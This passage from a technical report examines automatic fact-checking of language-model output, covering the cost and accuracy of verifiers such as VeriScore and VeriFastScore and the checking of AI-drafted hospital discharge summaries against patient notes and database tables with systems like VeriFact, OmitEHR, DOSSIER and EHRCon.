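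Searches cost far less than model calls. At the rate Rajendhran and colleagues quote, $0.75 per 1,000 searches, VeriScore's 23 searches cost less than two cents and SAFE's 115 about nine cents. Song and colleagues estimated in 2024 that SAFE's instructions for rewriting claims and judging relevance cost about $1.70 per 100 claims, before adding any text to check. That comes to 39 cents for 23 claims and covers only two of the eight calls. Processing 100 claims one after another with GPT-4 took 35 minutes.

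VeriScore was expensive too when it ran on OpenAI's models. Checking 400 responses cost $1,038, or about $2.60 each. The human fact-checkers in the FActScore study cost $4 per response, or 10 to 15 cents per fact. They were paid $15 to $25 an hour, so $4 covered 10 to 16 minutes of work.

The automatic check was roughly six to ten times cheaper per sentence, although the two prices are similar, because Song and colleagues' responses averaged about 40 sentences and the biographies had six to ten. The saving per claim was smaller because some responses were long stories with almost nothing to check. Model prices change quickly, so the number of calls is a better guide to future costs than these dollar amounts.

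### Cheaper checks and what they give up

Replacing a large commercial model with a small trained one reduces the price of each call. Song and colleagues trained two open models, one to extract claims and one to verify them, on examples from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On a single graphics processor, extracting claims from 400 responses took about four hours, and verifying 10,000 claims took about two. The running cost is then mainly electricity and hardware.

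A small model may do well only on text like its training data. VeriFastScore's macro-F1 fell from 70.6 on its own test set to 65.0 on FaStFact-Bench. The F1 score for how well its claims matched the labelled ones also fell, from 81 to 46.

VeriFastScore reduces the number of model calls by batching, or handling many claims in one call. It searches for each sentence of the response and combines the results, about 186 short excerpts. A trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters then reads the response and the excerpts once and returns a list of claims with verdicts. GPT-4o, given the same task in a prompt with three examples, found no claims in 29% of the responses, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with VeriScore's, compared with 0.80 for the trained model.

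Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, but the average times in their paper give a smaller figure.

| | Search | Model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 21.4 s | 83.0 s | 104.4 s |
| VeriFastScore | 13.5 s | 9.5 s | 23.0 s |
| Ratio of the averages | 1.6 | 8.7 | 4.5 |
| Reported speedup | 1.9 | 9.9 | 6.6 |

They estimated the speedup from 200 responses but don't say how they calculated it. They may have averaged the speedups of individual responses, which can give a higher number than comparing total times. If one response goes from 100 seconds to 10 and another from 30 to 15, the average speedup is 6, but the total time falls from 130 seconds to 25, a factor of 5.2. Total time matters to someone checking a large batch of responses, so 4.5 is the relevant figure.

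Batching can cause some claims to be missed. One of the researchers reviewed 401 of VeriFastScore's claims from 21 responses. None was invented, but the model had missed claims in about 29% of the responses. In half of those, it had listed claims only from the last few sentences. The score of such a response could be too low, because models tend to make more mistakes towards the end of a long answer.

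The same review found that 8.5% of all verdicts were wrong. This is consistent with the 36% false-support rate on FaStFact-Bench, which is the share of unsupported claims that were judged supported. Three quarters of the wrong verdicts were false support, often because an excerpt about a similar person or a different period partly matched the claim. This is more likely when one call contains the evidence for every claim.

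Sharing evidence between claims reduces the number of searches, but the evidence may fit each claim less well. Only 17% of the pages that VeriScore found by searching for individual claims also turned up when VeriFastScore searched for whole sentences. EAVer shares evidence across groups of claims through memos. When Zheng and colleagues removed the memos, searches rose from 4.1 to 5.7 per response on FaStFact-Bench and false support rose from 36% to 40%, so in their test sharing saved searches without making the verdicts worse. But a memo with a wrong date can make every verdict in its group wrong. Because such mistakes cluster, a score based on 1,000 claims with shared evidence is less certain than one based on 1,000 independent verdicts.

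EAVer also skips searches when the model's confidence is high. Making it search for every group nearly doubled the searches, to 7.7 per response, but left false support unchanged at 36%. On the VeriFastScore set, 85% of its verdicts on high-confidence claims were right, compared with 67% for medium confidence and 80% for low. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model searches precisely for unfamiliar names but broadly for half-familiar facts, and that the broad searches return misleading pages. Skipping the search may be sensible for a famous person's biography, but it would defeat the purpose of checking a patient's record, because no model could have learned in training whether she stopped taking metformin on 3 May.

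Replacing paid searches with a free local source, as *FactAlign* did with Wikipedia, suits only topics that the source covers well.

### Comparing, flagging and approving

Comparing systems requires the least accuracy from a verifier, because mistakes that affect every system equally don't change their ranking. A large gap between two similar systems is therefore good evidence of a real difference, but a gap of two or three points is not. Godbole and Jia recommend checking the verifier by hand on claims from both systems before concluding that one makes fewer errors.

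Such a check is affordable. If 5% of a system's claims are unsupported, a person has to label about 2,000 claims to find 100 unsupported ones. At 10 to 15 cents per label, that costs $200 to $300. With those 100 claims, one could measure a false-support rate of 40% to within about ten points either way, which is enough to show whether the verifier is much more lenient with one system than with the other.

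Flagging claims for a reader is also reasonable, provided the reader knows that unflagged claims may still be wrong. In the example with 1,000 claims, the reader checks only the 49 flagged claims and finds 30 of the 50 errors. The share of errors in the remaining text falls from 5% to about 2%. This is well worth the small effort if the reader would otherwise check nothing. But a reader who would otherwise have read everything carefully could, by relying on the flags, miss errors they would have caught. The flags also become less useful as models get more accurate, because a larger share of them are false alarms. A reader who finds that three in four are false alarms may stop looking at them.

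Current verifiers are not nearly accurate enough to approve text without a human reading it. Suppose each response makes 20 claims, each with a 5% chance of being unsupported, and the system approves every response in which the verifier flags no claims. Before the check, 64% of responses contain an error. Among the approved ones, about 35% still do, if the mistakes are independent. Reducing that to 1% would require a false-support rate of about 1%, but the lowest in Zheng and colleagues' comparison is 36%.

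A stricter verifier can accept fewer unsupported claims, but it also rejects more supported ones. The lowest false-support rate that Godbole and Jia measured was 9%, for MiniCheck-RoBERTa on one dataset, where it also rejected 40% of the supported claims. With 20 claims per response, it would flag almost every response, so a person would still have to read nearly all of them.

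## Checking hospital summaries against a patient's notes

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary for whoever treats the patient next. Its central part, the brief hospital course, describes what happened during the stay. Language models can now draft this part. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a small pilot in one hospital unit. Errors in the drafts were rare, and physicians reported less burnout but saved only a modest amount of time.

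The patient's own notes are the obvious source for checking such a draft. They are much harder to use than Wikipedia.

### How notes differ from an encyclopedia

Doctors and nurses write notes for colleagues, often in a hurry, while Wikipedia's editors write full sentences for strangers and correct a page when something changes. *FACTEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) describes notes full of acronyms and ungrammatical shorthand, where one phrase about a chest X-ray can contain a finding, its position and its cause. Models sometimes misread this shorthand. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026) found that models rewriting hospital notes had confused blood pressure values with breathing rates.

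A record also has many authors, who write for different purposes. A nursing note describes the patient at one moment, while a discharge summary covers the whole stay. Two notes can conflict because one is wrong, or because each was correct on the day it described. Unlike a birth date in a biography, some facts in a record stop being true. For the invented patient, "takes metformin 500 mg twice daily" was true only until 3 May.

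Clinicians often paste text from an earlier note into the next one, which makes old facts look new. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) call this copy-forward documentation in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*. If a doctor pasted the metformin entry into a note on 8 May, the record would contain a recent but false statement that she takes it. Relative dates cause a similar problem, because "last week" refers to a different week when copied into a later note. Language models may also add padding and overstated diagnoses to the notes they write. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* examines how these affect other models that read the notes later.

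A symptom's absence from the notes is also ambiguous. The patient may not have had it, nobody may have asked, or someone may have asked and not written down the answer. Some notes fill the gap with a standard phrase. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "All other systems reviewed and are negative". Read literally, that phrase means the patient had none of dozens of symptoms, whether or not the doctor asked about each one.

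Finally, a record can be very long. Cahoon and colleagues sampled 68 patients with at least 100 notes each. The median patient had 400 notes, and one had 9,319. Few verifiers could process that many notes for every claim, so most systems index the notes and retrieve a small part of them.

### Splitting the notes into facts

One way to build the index is to split the notes into atomic facts, as FActScore splits a biography. Munnangi and colleagues tested how well four models do this. They used 2,168 procedure notes, nursing notes, daily progress notes and discharge summaries from three American hospital systems. They gave each model a version of the FActScore prompt with two worked examples from clinical notes.

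OpenAI's o1-mini extracted 1.55 facts per sentence from discharge summaries, 2.6 times as many as Llama 3 8B, which extracted 0.60.

GPT-4o scored the extracted facts on precision, the share of facts that followed from the note, and recall, the share of the note's sentences that followed from the list of facts. The table shows the results for procedure notes.

| Model | Facts per sentence | Precision | Recall | Weighted recall |
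|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.45 | 98.5% | 78.7% | 92.4% |
| o1-mini | 1.45 | 97.8% | 78.4% | 93.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.12 | 95.9% | 64.2% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.89 | 84.2% | 49.4% | 73.7% |

Plain recall is too low because it counts a stray number or unit as a missed sentence, and counts a whole sentence as missed if any part of it is missing. Weighted recall excludes the fragments and gives more weight to sentences with more facts. But it estimates the number of facts in a sentence by counting the generated facts that resemble it, so a sentence the models skipped may get too little weight. The true figure is probably between the two. On discharge summaries, GPT-4o's precision was 97.0%, its plain recall 79.0% and its weighted recall 86.9%.

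GPT-4o also graded its own output. Clinical experts labelled 1,036 of the pairs and disagreed with 14% of its verdicts that one text followed from the other. All the percentages may therefore be somewhat too high, but that wouldn't explain why recall was lower than precision for every model.

Experts also read the fact lists for 20 notes. They judged every GPT-4o fact correct, compared with 45% of Llama's. Only one of the 20 lists was complete, by a strict standard that counted a list as incomplete if it left out any detail. In an example from the paper, all four models omitted the report's status as final, which rarely matters, and the radiologist's comparison with an earlier X-ray, which could matter. Some lists for long notes had more than 200 facts and still left things out.

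### Newer models

These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably leave out less. Two studies from 2026 use Gemini 2.5 to split notes into facts, but neither measures how complete the lists are.

Liu, Soni and Nguyen used the *FACTEHR* method to study a different task, in which small models rewrote hospital notes in fluent prose. Gemini 2.5 then split both versions into facts and compared them. When Llama 3.1 8B rewrote notes of more than 2,000 words whole, it kept only 31% of the original facts. Rewriting in chunks of about 150 words raised this to 79%, but precision fell from 90% to 87%, because a model given only part of a note sometimes fills in the rest with unsupported details. Splitting notes into facts chunk by chunk probably involves the same trade-off. If Gemini missed a fact in the original note, the comparison would not count it as lost.

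Cahoon and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn 63,878 notes into dated facts such as "Patient was diagnosed with Type 2 Diabetes (2021-09-13)". The model replaced relative dates with calendar dates and removed duplicates, which reduced the text to about a third of its original length. It then wrote questions that a doctor might ask when admitting the patient, with answers based on those facts. Physicians reviewed 675 of the questions and judged the list of supporting facts complete for 99.7% of them.

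That figure is much better than one in 20, but it measures something narrower. The physicians judged whether a handful of facts was enough for one answer, and the model had written both the question and the answer from facts it had already extracted. If the model had missed the invented patient's rash after penicillin, it could not have based a question on the rash, and the omission would probably not have affected the result.

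### What a gap in the index does

A true claim looks unsupported if the fact it depends on is missing from the index. Suppose a summary makes 100 claims and the notes support 95 of them. Suppose also that the index lacks 15% of the facts in the notes, roughly the share that GPT-4o missed in progress notes by the more generous measure. If each claim depends on one fact that appears only once, even a perfect verifier would pass only about 81 claims and flag the other 19, including 14 false alarms.

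Repetition in the notes makes losing a fact less likely. If a fact appears in three notes and the decomposer misses each mention independently, it misses all three only 0.3% of the time. The mistakes are probably not independent, though, because a model can misread the same abbreviation every time. Facts recorded only once are the most likely to be lost, and they can be among the most important, such as a drug reaction or the date a treatment stopped.

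A gap can also make a false claim look true. If the decomposer kept "metformin 500 mg twice daily" from the invented patient's record but dropped "stopped on 3 May", the index would support the claim that she still takes the drug. If it dropped her rash after penicillin, "She has no drug allergies" would be labelled "not mentioned" instead of "contradicted".

### VeriFact, step by step

The most thorough test of the method on patients' notes comes from Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*. Their system, developed at Stanford, is unrelated to the coverage benchmark of the same name. It splits both the summary and the notes:

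1. The program cuts the summary into passages of up to 128 tokens, preferably where the topic changes.
2. It splits each passage into claims. In one version these are whole sentences. In the other, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters writes atomic claims, each linking one subject to one object.
3. It splits every note in the patient's record in the same way and stores the results in a database, with the date and time, the type of note and the type of author.
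4. For each claim, it searches the database both by meaning and by shared words. It removes exact duplicates, and another model ranks what is left by relevance to the claim.
5. It gives the best 50 or fewer facts to the judge, which is the same Llama model with a different prompt.
6. The judge answers "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed" and gives a reason.
7. The program reports the share of claims with each verdict and summarises the reasons.

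"Not Addressed" means what the rest of this report calls "not mentioned". "Not Supported" is broader than "contradicted", because it also includes claims that are only partly supported. *CARE* (2026), a system for checking medical summaries, has a separate "partial" label for claims whose core is right but whose details are imprecise or incomplete. A doctor might correct such a claim quickly but would want to investigate a contradiction.

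One example is a model's summary for a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection. VeriFact split the summary into 30 claims and found 27 supported. It caught a real error, the claim that doctors had put him on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, they had done so for a procedure.

In the same example, VeriFact labelled the man's history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, "Not Supported" on the grounds that the retrieved facts didn't mention it. By the system's own definitions, the verdict should have been "Not Addressed".

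Chung and colleagues tried giving the judge 5, 10, 25 and 50 facts. Performance improved with more facts and was still rising at 50, the most their hardware allowed. Searching the whole record also worked better than searching only the current hospital stay. Cahoon and colleagues describe a patient with a cough and breathlessness for whom a search of the whole record found a 2019 lung test showing severe obstruction. A model reading only the most recent notes had missed it.

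The order of the facts and the format of their dates made little difference. Chung and colleagues sorted the facts either by relevance, without dates, or by time, with calendar dates or the number of days before discharge. They concluded that the judge was insensitive to time information. This is worrying because facts in a patient's notes can go out of date. The result may mean that few claims in the test depended on dates, or that the judge ignored dates when they did matter.

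### 1,618 hours of chart review

To test the system, Chung and colleagues used the records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of anonymised notes from a Boston hospital. Each patient had two brief hospital courses, one by a clinician and one by the Llama model. The researchers split each course in two ways, into sentences and into atomic claims, which gave 13,290 statements in total.

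Three clinicians, from a group of 25, labelled each statement by searching the patient's notes. They did not see the summary the statement came from or know whether a person or a model had written it. The majority decided the label. For 478 statements, all three chose different labels, so two more physicians reviewed them, and a third helped settle any remaining disagreement.

The first round took 1,618 hours, or about 65 hours per clinician and 2.4 minutes per label. Fact-checkers in the FActScore study needed roughly 20 to 30 seconds per fact, estimated from their pay, so searching a patient's notes took roughly five to seven times as long as searching Wikipedia. No hospital could do this routinely, which is the best argument for an automatic check, even one that makes mistakes.

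Of the sentences in clinicians' summaries, 19.8% were fragments, instructions or questions rather than proper statements. Only 0.4% of the atomic claims from the same summaries had this problem, because the model rewrote the fragments as full sentences. Clinicians also agreed more often on how to label atomic claims than sentences, since a sentence with one true and one false part has no single right label.

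### Does VeriFact beat clinicians?

VeriFact's best agreement with the final labels was 92.7%, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. From this comparison, the paper's abstract concludes that VeriFact probably exceeds the average clinician's ability to check facts against a record. In a Mayo Clinic review in *Artificial Authority*, Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026) repeat the claim that the system can match or exceed average clinician performance.

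VeriFact's 92.7% is for sentences, while the clinicians' 88.5% is for atomic claims. The table compares VeriFact and the clinicians on the same type of unit.

| Summaries and units | Agreement between two clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the final label |
|---|---|---|
| By the model, atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| By the model, sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| By clinicians, atomic claims | 73.3% | 79.2% (negative labels merged) |
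| By clinicians, sentences | 66.6% | 78.5% (negative labels merged) |

VeriFact's lead shrinks to 0.3 points on atomic claims and grows to eight points on sentences. The last two rows can't be used to compare VeriFact with the clinicians, because the clinicians chose among three labels, while VeriFact's figures count "Not Supported" and "Not Addressed" as the same answer.

Even the first two rows show different measures. The clinicians' figure is how often two individuals agree, and either of them may be wrong. VeriFact is instead compared with a majority verdict, in which voting has removed many individual mistakes. Anyone who is usually right will agree more often with the majority than with another individual.

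A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are only two possible labels, and each clinician is right 94% of the time, with independent mistakes. Then:

agreement between two clinicians = 0.94² + 0.06² = 89%

chance that the majority of three is right = 0.94³ + 3 × 0.94² × 0.06 = 99%

agreement of a fourth clinician with that majority = 0.94 × 0.99 + 0.06 × 0.01 = 93%

Clinicians who agree with one another about as often as these did on atomic claims would therefore score around 93% on VeriFact's measure, well above VeriFact's 88.8%. For sentences, if each clinician were accurate 92% of the time, two clinicians would agree 85% of the time and each would agree with the majority about 90% of the time, slightly below VeriFact's 92.7%.

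In practice, clinicians' mistakes are not independent. They tend to get the same difficult statements wrong, and on those the majority is not much more reliable than one person. A fourth clinician would then score closer to 88.5% on atomic claims and 84.7% on sentences. VeriFact is therefore probably no better than a clinician on atomic claims, and may be about four points worse, but it is probably somewhere between two and eight points better on sentences. The comparison also slightly favors VeriFact because Chung and colleagues tested many settings on the same 100 patients and reported the best result.

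High overall agreement is also weak evidence that the system catches errors, because most statements in the model's summaries were supported. If 90% were supported, as in the example of the man with the infected bile ducts, a judge that always answered "Supported" would score 90% without reading anything.

### The published version

The final paper appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the matching dataset, which has 13,070 statements instead of 13,290 and adds judgements by newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families.

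HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports that the main result rose to 93.2%, again compared with 88.5% for clinicians. A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Verifying Facts in Patient Care Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), gives the same figures and more detail, but it gets the paper's publication date wrong, so its other details need some caution.

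According to the post, the best judge was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to reason. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised agreement by about seven points, and reasoning before answering added four or five more. Llama 3.1 8B reached 86%. The post doesn't specify whether the 93.2% figure covers sentences or atomic claims. If it covers atomic claims and mistakes are independent, the new judge would be about level with the fourth clinician in the simple model above.

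The post also reports that the advice on splitting changed after the preprint. In the published version, atomic claims were the better unit for the summary, but whole sentences were better for the notes, with 100 sentences per claim working best. The preprint could not show this difference because it always used the same unit for both. It also gave sentences an advantage, because 50 sentences contain roughly as much information as 110 atomic facts. The researchers suspect that splitting the notes loses information, which would fit the gaps that Munnangi and colleagues found.

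### Weak agreement on errors

Clinicians disagreed most about claims that the notes don't support, which are the claims a checker is mainly useful for finding. When at least one of the three clinicians chose "Not Supported", the average agreement between two clinicians was only 31% to 34%, depending on the type of summary and unit. When at least one chose "Not Addressed", it was 31% to 51%.

Part of this comes from selection, because looking only at statements with at least one negative label leaves out the easy cases where all three clinicians chose "Supported". If two clinicians choose one label and the third another, one of the three pairs agrees, which gives 33%. But the figures also imply that, overall, all three clinicians chose "Not Supported" for fewer than one in ten of the statements where any of them did. The final "Not Supported" labels therefore come mostly from split votes,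 so any false-support rate based on them would be uncertain.

Compared with clinicians, VeriFact assigned "Not Supported" too often and "Not Addressed" too rarely. With the settings that Chung and colleagues examined most closely, it labeled no sentences from the model's summaries "Not Addressed". Merging these two negative labels raised its agreement with clinicians on clinician-written summaries by 10% to 15%.

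Merging them also hides which claims a doctor should correct and which the doctor only needs to ask the patient about. A reader might still be able to tell the two apart from the judge's reasons, but would have to read every one.

Dua and colleagues require an exact quotation from the notes for each positive verdict, so that a doctor can quickly check whether the quoted line is about the right date or drug. This doesn't work for "Not Addressed" verdicts, because no quotation can show that something is missing.

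### Summaries that clinicians wrote

VeriFact was less accurate on clinicians' summaries than on the model's, even with the negative labels merged. The main cause seems to be that the clinicians knew things that weren't in the notes. The model had only the notes in MIMIC-III, which come mostly from intensive care, along with radiology and cardiology reports. The clinicians had also seen notes from other wards and outpatient visits, and had talked with the patient and with colleagues, so many of their true statements had no support in the notes available to VeriFact.

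A low score for a clinician's summary is therefore not evidence that it contains more errors than the model's. The clinicians' summaries were also longer, with a median of 334 words compared with 164 for the model's, which condensed the notes heavily.

The same problem can arise with a model's draft. If a doctor corrects the draft from memory and adds what the family said that morning, the checker will flag the additions. Chung and colleagues expect that editing could lower VeriFact's agreement on atomic claims from 88.8% towards 79.2%. A hospital could avoid some of these false alarms by checking the draft before the doctor edits it, but the doctor's own mistakes would then go unchecked.

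### Errors from the splitting

One of VeriFact's atomic claims was "The transthoracic echocardiogram showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis." This makes no sense, because the test is an ultrasound of the heart and orbital cellulitis is an infection around the eye. The original sentence listed four kinds of test and then three conditions that they had ruled out. A doctor would know which test went with which condition, but the decomposer matched these two incorrectly.

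Pairing every test with every condition in that sentence would produce 12 claims, many of them meaningless, such as "the heart scan showed no eye infection." A judge might reject this claim because no note contains it, or accept it because a heart scan never shows an eye infection. The summary would then lose or gain credit for a claim it didn't make.

The same mistake does more harm in the notes, because the system then treats the invented statement as a fact about the patient. Lin and colleagues therefore keep whole sentences from the notes. A program that splits text into sentences gives the same result every time and preserves the original wording, while a language model has to process every note and can drop or change clinical details. However, a sentence may depend on a heading or a neighbouring line for its meaning, so the index also needs to store where each sentence came from.

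### Errors in the record

Even a perfect index contains any mistakes in the notes. Chung and colleagues instruct the judge to treat the retrieved facts as correct, but they acknowledge that records contain misdiagnoses, misunderstandings and outdated copied text. When a clinician corrects an error in a new note, the old notes don't change, and the search can still retrieve them.

Copying can also hide a correction. Suppose 60 of the invented patient's notes mention, in slightly different words, that she takes metformin, and one later note records that she stopped. VeriFact removes only exact duplicates, so the 50 facts it retrieves for "She takes metformin" could all come from the earlier notes. Even if the fact about stopping were retrieved, the judge would have to give it more weight than the 49 earlier ones, and the experiments with dates give little reason to expect that.

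Removing near-duplicates, as Cahoon and colleagues do, leaves more room for the correction, but the date that remains can mislead. If someone copied an old prescription forward, keeping only the latest mention would make it look current. Keeping only the first mention would hide any later review in which a doctor confirmed the prescription.

Missing records cause the opposite problem. If a patient is new to a hospital and the old notes haven't arrived, VeriFact will label much of an accurate summary "Not Addressed". The score then mostly reflects how much of the patient's history the hospital has.

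The judge's worked examples can also contain errors. In one, a summary describes a patient's diabetes as poorly controlled, although her HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 6.8%. The verdict of "Not Supported" is reasonable, because 6.8% usually means good control in someone with diabetes. But the explanation calls 6.8% normal, although doctors diagnose diabetes at 6.5% or above. Reading a judge's reasons can reveal such mistakes, but only to someone who knows the medicine.

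### What the notes contain and the summary omits

VeriFact checks only what a summary states, so it misses omissions, which seem to be recent models' worst mistakes. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians reviewed 147 AI-written chart summaries and found 46 omissions but only five unsupported statements. Cahoon and colleagues found a similar pattern when nine models answered questions about patients' records. An automatic check traced 99.2% of the facts in a sample of answers to the notes, but the best model gave only 78% of the facts in the reference answers. Older models invented more. Lin and colleagues also cite a study of GPT-4's emergency department summaries, in which 42% of the summaries contained unsupported statements and 47% had omissions.

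To find omissions, a checker has to decide which of the thousands of sentences in the notes belong in a summary. *OmitEHR* learns this from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common. Lin and colleagues took 5,000 hospital stays, whose notes contained 2.9 million sentences, and had GPT-5 mini label whether the clinician's summary reflected each sentence. They then trained a smaller model to predict those labels. For a new patient, this model picks the 100 sentences a clinician would most likely include, and a language model checks whether the draft covers each one. The check takes less than 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents.

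In a test on 25 hospital stays, two clinicians reviewed the top ten possible omissions that the system found in each summary. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful, compared with 3.3 when a language model ranked the sentences instead. Requiring both clinicians to agree would have lowered these averages. Judging whether a summary reflects a sentence is difficult even for experts. In a separate test, two clinicians labelled 300 sentences and agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.65. GPT-5 mini agreed less with each of them, at 0.45 and 0.41.

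The system also learns from clinicians what to include in a hospital summary. If they rarely mention a relative's cancer, it will rarely flag the omission, even for a patient whose treatment depends on that family history.

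## Checking claims against tables, codes and dates

Besides notes, a patient record contains tables of prescriptions, laboratory results, vital signs and diagnoses, which Stanford's VeriFact does not search. Many of the doses and test results in a summary have a row in one of these tables, so a checker could look them up there instead of searching for a note that mentions them.

### Why a row is not a sentence

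A table row is already close to an atomic fact, so nobody has to split it, but its meaning depends on the column headings, unit, code and time. Suppose the invented patient's laboratory table contains three results for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work less well.

| Test | Value | Unit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 0.9 | mg/dL | 2 May |
| Creatinine | 1.3 | mg/dL | 6 May |
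| Creatinine | 97 | µmol/L | 9 May |

A checker can verify "Her creatinine was 1.3 mg/dL on 6 May" from one row, but "Her creatinine rose" requires comparing at least two. The checker has to convert the units, because the 9 May value of 97 µmol/L is about 1.1 mg/dL. A program that ignored the units would find a seventyfold increase from 6 to 9 May. The checker also has to decide which dates to compare, because the value rose from 2 to 6 May, fell from 6 to 9 May, and rose slightly over the whole week.

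Programs also lose facts when they treat a table as ordinary text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, extracted facts from Wikipedia to make training data for language models. On 500 articles that they checked themselves, a method with separate instructions for tables, lists and prose recovered 82.4% of the facts in lists and tables, compared with 48.7% for a single pass that ignored the layout. Some of the gap may come from using only one pass. Hospital databases have more regular columns than Wikipedia pages, but a number separated from its heading is hard to turn into a fact in any source.

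### One claim, step by step

Suppose the claim is "She takes metformin", from the response of 10 May. Checking it against tables takes six steps:

1. Identify the drug. The response might have used a brand name, such as Glucophage.
2. Map the drug to a code. One drug can have several codes, for example for the ingredient, for each tablet strength and for pills that combine it with another drug.
3. Choose the table. A prescription table shows what a doctor ordered, and an administration table shows what a nurse gave. Neither shows what the patient takes at home.
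4. Choose the time window. "Takes" refers to 10 May, so the prescription must have started by then and not ended earlier.
5. Run the query and compare the result with the claim. The patient's prescription ended on 3 May, so the query returns no rows.
6. Decide what the empty result means.

Running the query again without the date condition would return the prescription that ended on 3 May, which contradicts the claim. If that query had also returned nothing, the patient might never have had the drug, the checker might have missed a code, or a doctor elsewhere might have prescribed it. An empty result counts against the claim only if the table should list all her medicines.

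A mistake in step 4 could do more harm. If the query didn't check the end date, it would return the old prescription and the claim would pass.

### DOSSIER: turning a claim into a query

In *DOSSIER*, Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The model receives the claim and the names of the tables and columns, but none of the patient's data, so a hospital could use a commercial model without sending it the record.

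Before the model writes the query, other programs find the medical terms in the claim and attach codes from the Unified Medical Language System, which gives synonyms a shared code. The hospital's own computer then runs the query on the patient's tables and on a graph of 7.3 million general medical facts. Because the graph includes the fact that nitroprusside is a vasodilator, a drug that widens blood vessels, the claim that a patient received a vasodilator can match a row that names only nitroprusside.

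The model also specifies how many rows would make the claim true. For "given a vasodilator at least twice", two or more rows make it true and one makes it false. If there are no rows, or the query fails, DOSSIER returns "Not Enough Information". This is cautious but inconsistent, since finding one dose refutes the claim but finding none leaves it undecided. For the metformin claim, a correct query would also return "Not Enough Information", although the record contradicts the claim.

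To test DOSSIER, Zhang and colleagues generated 4,250 claims from 20 templates and the tables of 100 hospital admissions in MIMIC-III, which VeriFact's developers also used. A handwritten query for each template supplied the correct labels. The table compares DOSSIER, using Anthropic's Claude 2, with a version without the codes or the medical graph, and with MedAlpaca, a small medical model that read retrieved rows directly.

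| What the claim requires | DOSSIER | Without codes or graph | MedAlpaca reading rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table | 84.2% | 79.3% | 52.8% |
| Two tables | 74.7% | 82.6% | 44.6% |
| One table and medical knowledge | 68.9% | 50.2% | 41.5% |
| Two tables and medical knowledge | 75.1% | 55.0% | 37.3% |

The codes and the graph helped greatly when a claim required medical knowledge, but lowered accuracy on the simpler two-table claims. Half of the claims were labeled "Not Enough Information", so a program that always gave that answer would be right 50% of the time. At best, MedAlpaca did little better than that. MedAlpaca was a much weaker model than Claude 2, so its results don't show that querying is better than reading in general.

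Zhang and colleagues examined 50 of DOSSIER's errors and traced 29 to a missing or unsuitable code. For the claim that a patient had received a product containing penicillin, for instance, the tagging programs returned the code for a penicillin allergy. Faulty query logic caused another 11 errors. When Claude 2 reworded 500 claims, accuracy on them fell from 79.4% to 73.8%, so it would probably be lower on sentences from real summaries than on templates.

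The researchers inspected 100 cases in which DOSSIER had correctly answered true or false, and in all of them the rows it returned were sound evidence. DOSSIER used about 2,000 tokens per claim, compared with an estimated 50,000 for giving a model a record of 10,000 rows.

### EHRCon: comparing notes with tables

DOSSIER treats the tables as correct, but people make mistakes in tables as well as in notes. *EHRCon* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) therefore checks only whether the two agree, without assuming that either is correct. Its annotators compared 4,101 items in 105 MIMIC-III notes with 13 tables and labelled 1,168 of the items (28%) inconsistent.

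If a note gave an exact time, the table had to have a row for that time. A looser phrase, such as "around the time of admission", allowed a day on either side. For an item with no time, the annotators searched the whole stay if the note was a discharge summary, or a day either side of the note's date if it was a daily note. When a query returned nothing, they removed its conditions one by one to find the mismatch.

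Time accounted for 56% of the discrepancies, and 58% of those were differences of one hour, or about a third of all discrepancies. Kwon and colleagues suspect the record software caused these one-hour differences. Allowing an hour's difference would stop them from being flagged, but it would also hide a dose that a nurse really gave an hour late. Some other mismatches may come from the changes made to anonymize MIMIC-III.

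The researchers also built CheckEHR, which uses a language model in eight stages to find the items in a note and write a query for each. With GPT-3.5, it found and correctly labelled 61% of the annotated items, compared with 10% when the same model did the whole task in one step. Of the items it extracted, 49% were both relevant and correctly labelled. Of the relevant items it extracted, 86% were correctly labelled.

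CheckEHR had more difficulty finding and interpreting the items than querying the tables. In a test on a quarter of the data, giving it the correct items raised the 61% figure to 76%. Supplying the correct times, tables and values as well raised the figure to 93%.

Kwon and colleagues repeated the test with OMOP, a standard database format that lets hospitals combine their data for research, and the results were similar or worse. One reason was that an OMOP entry can put a drug's name, strength, manufacturer and number of tablets in a single label.

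### Trends and interpretations

EHRCon's main test covers only numbers and simple events. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) added statements that take interpretation or several table rows to check. To check "anaemia on admission", an annotator looks for a haemoglobin result in the anaemic range within a day of admission. If a note describes a fever that began on day 6 after three days without one, the recorded temperatures must be normal on days 3 to 5 and high on day 6.

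The new benchmark has 8,042 items from 105 notes, checked against 14 tables. Annotators labelled 27% of the items inconsistent. For 48.7% of these, the tables had no evidence for the statement, and for the rest, the tables conflicted with it.

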